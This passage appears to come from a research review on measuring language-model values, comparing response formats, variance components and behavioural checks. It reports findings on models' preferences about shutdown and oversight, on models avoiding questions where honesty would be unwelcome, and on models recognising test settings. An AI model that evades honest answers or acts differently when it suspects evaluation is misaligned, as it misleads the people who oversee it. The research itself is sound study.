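The formats also differed in which models they could measure. In 34 of the 35 configurations, at least 96% of the free answers were usable, but 13 of the 15 base models gave no readable ratings. The chat version of Mistral Nemo gave readable choices every time but readable ratings only 5% of the time. The evidence about agreement between ratings and choices therefore comes from models that follow formatting instructions well, which may also be more consistent in other ways.

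### Why Huang found closer agreement

Huang got a more encouraging result with 18 dilemmas and 21 configurations of recent commercial models. For each configuration, Huang compared the decisions in its free responses with its acceptability ratings of the same dilemmas, and the median correlation was 0.87. The median correlation between free responses and forced choices was also 0.87, once the forced choices had been balanced for wording and order.

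The results most likely differ because Huang compared decisions while Chetvergov and colleagues compared values. Huang's free-response prompt described both courses of action, and the judge models only had to record which one the tested model chose. In *STONIC*, the model wrote its reply without being shown the supplied responses, and the scorer had to infer values from that reply. Two replies with the decision TELL count as full agreement in Huang's comparison, but they could get quite different value scores if one stresses honesty and the other care.

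Random noise is a less convincing explanation. *STONIC* collected only one answer to each question, whereas Huang averaged over many versions, but *STONIC*'s value profiles average over thousands of situations, so random errors should largely cancel out. The choice of models may matter more, since most of the *STONIC* models are much smaller than Huang's. Hiding the options probably matters too, because a model that hasn't seen them can propose something that matches neither, as GLM-4.7 did when it recommended a lawyer.

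Researchers could separate these explanations without collecting new answers from the models. A judge could read the *STONIC* free answers and record which supplied response, if any, each one matches. If these matches agreed closely with the models' choices, the gap would come mostly from inferring values. If many answers matched neither response, it would come from hiding the options. Running the value scorers on Huang's free responses would also test whether inferring values causes the gap.

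The correlation of 0.87 measures only how similarly the formats order the dilemmas, so there could still be a consistent shift between them, like the one in the honesty table. Huang's dilemmas ranged from strongly rejected to strongly approved, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than it would be among close calls. Most of the models also ordered the dilemmas similarly, so one model's free responses would probably correlate well with another model's ratings. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that the formats detect what is specific to a model.

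### Agreement scales and open text

Questions about political views usually ask for agreement on a numbered (Likert) scale. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared a five-point scale with open text on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Three judge models scored each open answer on the same scale. For the seven open-weight models in the main analysis, the two sets of scores correlated at .58, and 70.6% of the matched scores fell on the same side of the issue.

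Some of that disagreement comes from the judges. In a sample of 200 open answers, the judges' combined score fell on the same side as the human score 80.5% of the time. If every answer fell on one of two sides and the judges' errors were unrelated to the scale answers, the observed agreement of 70.6% would correspond to real agreement of about 84%. This estimate is rough because answers could also be neutral and the sample was not a simple random one, but it suggests that the formats agree more often than the observed figure indicates.

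Loaded wording also affected the formats differently. The researchers asked the same questions using terms favored by opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". In the open-weight models, changing the terms moved the answer to the other side of the issue in 24.0% of pairs on the agreement scale and 9.8% in open text. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had predicted larger effects in open text.

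They did find larger effects in the open-ended answers, in eight of ten models, when the question contained a one-sided claim. However, the two formats presented the claim differently. On the scale, the model could disagree that immigration takes jobs from American workers. The open question asked how immigration takes those jobs, so a model that just answers it will explain a claim it might otherwise reject. The difference may therefore come more from the wording of the question than from the open-ended format.

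*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Likert scales with forced choice in personality tests of six models. Forced choice separated the models more clearly, and temperature affected its scores less. Neither result proves that its scores are more accurate, because a fixed habit such as favouring the first option could also separate models and would hardly change with temperature.

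### Accepting an option and choosing it

*From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) compared forced choice with the simpler question of whether a model would take one particular action. It used 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible actions that served care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty. The models judged each action alone and also chose from all six. The table shows the results for GPT-4.

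| Value behind the action | Accepted when shown alone | Chosen from all six |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 95% | 21% |
| Sanctity | 91% | 7% |
| Authority | 89% | 11% |
| Liberty | 87% | 17% |
| Fairness | 82% | 39% |
| Loyalty | 62% | 5% |

Fairness comes fifth in one ranking and first in the other, and the rank correlation between the two is only 0.2. Many such differences are compatible with a stable set of preferences, although Jotautaitė and colleagues treat them as inconsistency. In one dilemma, a software manager discovers a security flaw that could expose users' data. The manager could warn the users, publish a report and consult senior management, so a model can reasonably accept all three actions and still rank one as best.

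The bigger problem is that a model that accepts nearly every action has similar acceptance rates for all six values, which makes them hard to rank. The published rates for all nine models fit this explanation. The four that accepted the fewest actions, three Claude models and Gemini 1.5 Flash, had rank correlations of 0.60 to 1 between the two formats, compared with 0.14 to 0.46 for the other five. The pattern is only suggestive, because there are just six values per model and three of the four models with high correlations are from one company. The models are also now old.

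Even the number of options can change the result. GPT-4o chose care over fairness 60% of the time when they were the only two options. When it had all six options, it chose fairness 33% of the time and care 29%. The result of comparing forced choice with another format may therefore depend on how many options the study offers.

### Splitting the variation between model and instrument

Correlations compare two formats at a time. To estimate how much the scores vary across a whole set of formats, researchers can divide the variation into parts called variance components. In the small example below, two models each get a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly they favour honesty in each of two dilemmas.

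| | Forced choice: office secret | Forced choice: job reference | Rating: office secret | Rating: job reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Model S | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

In forced choice, Model R scores 4 points higher on the office secret than on the job reference, and Model S scores the same on both, so the models' gaps differ by 4. In the ratings, Model R's gap is 0 and Model S's is 2, a difference of −2. The average of 4 and −2 is 1, which is the part of the difference that is stable across formats. Each format is 3 away from that average. Variance uses squared distances, so the stable part is 1² = 1 and the part that depends on the format is 3² = 9. In this example, 90% of the variation that distinguishes the models depends on the format. A real analysis also uses repeated runs of each question to estimate how much variation is random.

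Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, collected 11,400 answers for this kind of analysis, plus 128 from an open-ended interview that was excluded from it. The study used 15 outcomes that could affect a model, such as shutdown or losing its memory between conversations, rather than ordinary dilemmas. Eight models answered through five instruments, five times each. The instruments were a forced choice, a prediction of the model's own choice, a question about how much of one outcome is worth another, and two "ramps". In a ramp, the model collects points but has to accept an increasing penalty, and the researcher records where it stops. One ramp described the penalty in numbers and the other in words.

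| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| All models and instruments rank some outcomes above others | 17.9% |
| Instruments rank the outcomes differently, in the same way for every model | 29.7% |
| Models rank the outcomes differently, whatever the instrument | 2.7% |
| Models rank the outcomes differently, depending on the instrument | 18.6% |
| Answers differ between repeats | 31.1% |

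Hung's main result is that 87.6% of the variation that distinguishes models depends on the instrument. This figure is the fourth row divided by the sum of the third and fourth rows. The same calculation on simulated data with no instrument effect gave 28% on average, so the estimate is far above what the method would produce by chance.

The 87.6% leaves out the preferences that all the models share, so it isn't the proportion of a model's preferences that comes from the instrument. These shared preferences make up 17.9% of the total, much more than the stable differences between models. Measuring how far one model's ranking of the outcomes depends on the instrument requires all of the first four rows. The stable part is then 17.9% plus 2.7%, and the part that changes with the instrument is 29.7% plus 18.6%. Leaving out random differences between repeats, about 70% of the variation still depends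 on the instrument.

The instruments fell into groups. Forced choice correlated at .99 with the prediction of that choice, and the two ramps correlated at .86 with each other. The correlations between forced choice and the ramps were .01 and −.29. Hung notes that an error in the direction of the verbal ramp could have produced the negative correlation, but it wouldn't explain the one near zero.

These instruments differ in more than response format. A ramp measures what a model would put up with to earn points, while a forced choice measures which of two situations it prefers. The study therefore probably overstates the effect of changing the response format alone. The estimates also rest on only five of the eight models, because the other three had too many missing scores. One of the three was Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 18.4% of the scored questions and whose readable exchange rates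 were all zero.

Some outcomes were much easier to measure than others. Hung calculated a generalisability coefficient, the share of the variation in a result that a new set of instruments and repeats should reproduce. The coefficient was .89 for differences between models in their attitude to human oversight, but zero for differences in their attitude to the deletion of a model's weights and to leaving a distressing conversation. The five instruments found no stable difference between the models on these last two outcomes, which doesn't mean the models were indifferent to them.

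The coefficient for a model's whole profile was .35. Doubling the repeats from five to ten would raise it only to .38, but doubling the number of instruments would raise it to .52. Reaching .80 would take about 38 instruments, if the new ones differed from each other as much as these five did.

### Checking answers against behaviour

Formats can agree because they share a bias, so it helps to compare their results with the model's behaviour. Earlier sections described models whose rankings predicted their advice about donations but hardly affected how well they worked. Tagliabue and Dung tested behaviour differently, by charging or paying the model to enter rooms in their virtual building. In some sessions, the room with the model's favourite topics cost 20 coins to enter and the criticism room cost 2. In others, the favourite room paid 2 coins and the criticism room paid 20. The table shows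 the average number of letters read in each of the two rooms, with the favourite room first.

| Model | No prices | Favourite room costs most | Criticism room pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

Without prices, the free responses predicted behaviour in Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 but not in Sonnet 3.7, which spread its reading almost evenly over the four rooms. Opus 4 still slightly preferred its favourite room when criticism paid ten times as much, while the other two models favoured the reading that paid more.

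It's hard to say how strong a preference would have to be for a model to keep acting on it at these prices. The coins bought only entry, and the researchers never told the models what the coins were for. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it hadn't, and Sonnet 4 often got stuck repeating the same actions. The experiment also compares a favourite topic with criticism and chores, so it can't show whether behaviour would match a finer ranking, such as honesty just above loyalty.

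Wang and colleagues tested finer differences by having 20 models perform the tasks they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles, the same general pattern Mazeika and colleagues had found with hypothetical outcomes.

In one of their results, models that could pick which of two questions to answer avoided those where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was about 310 Elo points, which means that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. A model could choose TELL in every version of the office dilemma and still behave this way, since avoiding a question is different from lying, but a profile that ranks honesty first would not have predicted the avoidance.

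Researchers could measure the gap between stated and revealed preferences directly by offering a model the same pairs of tasks twice, once as a hypothetical choice and once where it has to do the task it chooses. If the rankings matched, the hypothetical format would be an easier substitute for that kind of task.

### When a dilemma looks like a test

A model may answer differently because it recognises a test, and neither agreement between formats nor a staged behavioural check can rule this out. In pilot runs of the letter experiment, Claude Opus 4 often suggested that the setting was a test of its reasoning, psychology or ethics, but it no longer did so in the main runs. Tagliabue and Dung suspect that the tone of the letters explains the change, because direct challenges to the model's values seemed more likely to prompt such comments.

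Many dilemmas don't resemble the problems people usually bring to an assistant. The office dilemma, for example, takes two sentences, mentions only morally relevant facts and offers two options that serve different values. Huang also reused published dilemmas and considers it plausible that the models had seen them in training. A model could then give the same remembered answer to each request, even though separate requests can't influence one another.

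Recognition could even make the formats agree more closely. If a model treats every version of the office dilemma as an ethics test and gives the answer it associates with a good assistant, its letters, ratings and free responses will all match, but it may behave differently with a real inbox.

A researcher could test whether recognition matters by placing the same conflict inside an ordinary task, such as a long email thread that the model has to summarise and answer. If the model warns the colleague roughly as often as it picks TELL in the short version, recognising the test probably makes little difference. If the rates differ, the cause could be recognition or one of the many details that the longer version adds. A remark about being tested in the model's reasoning shows that it suspected a test, but it could also suspect one without mentioning it.
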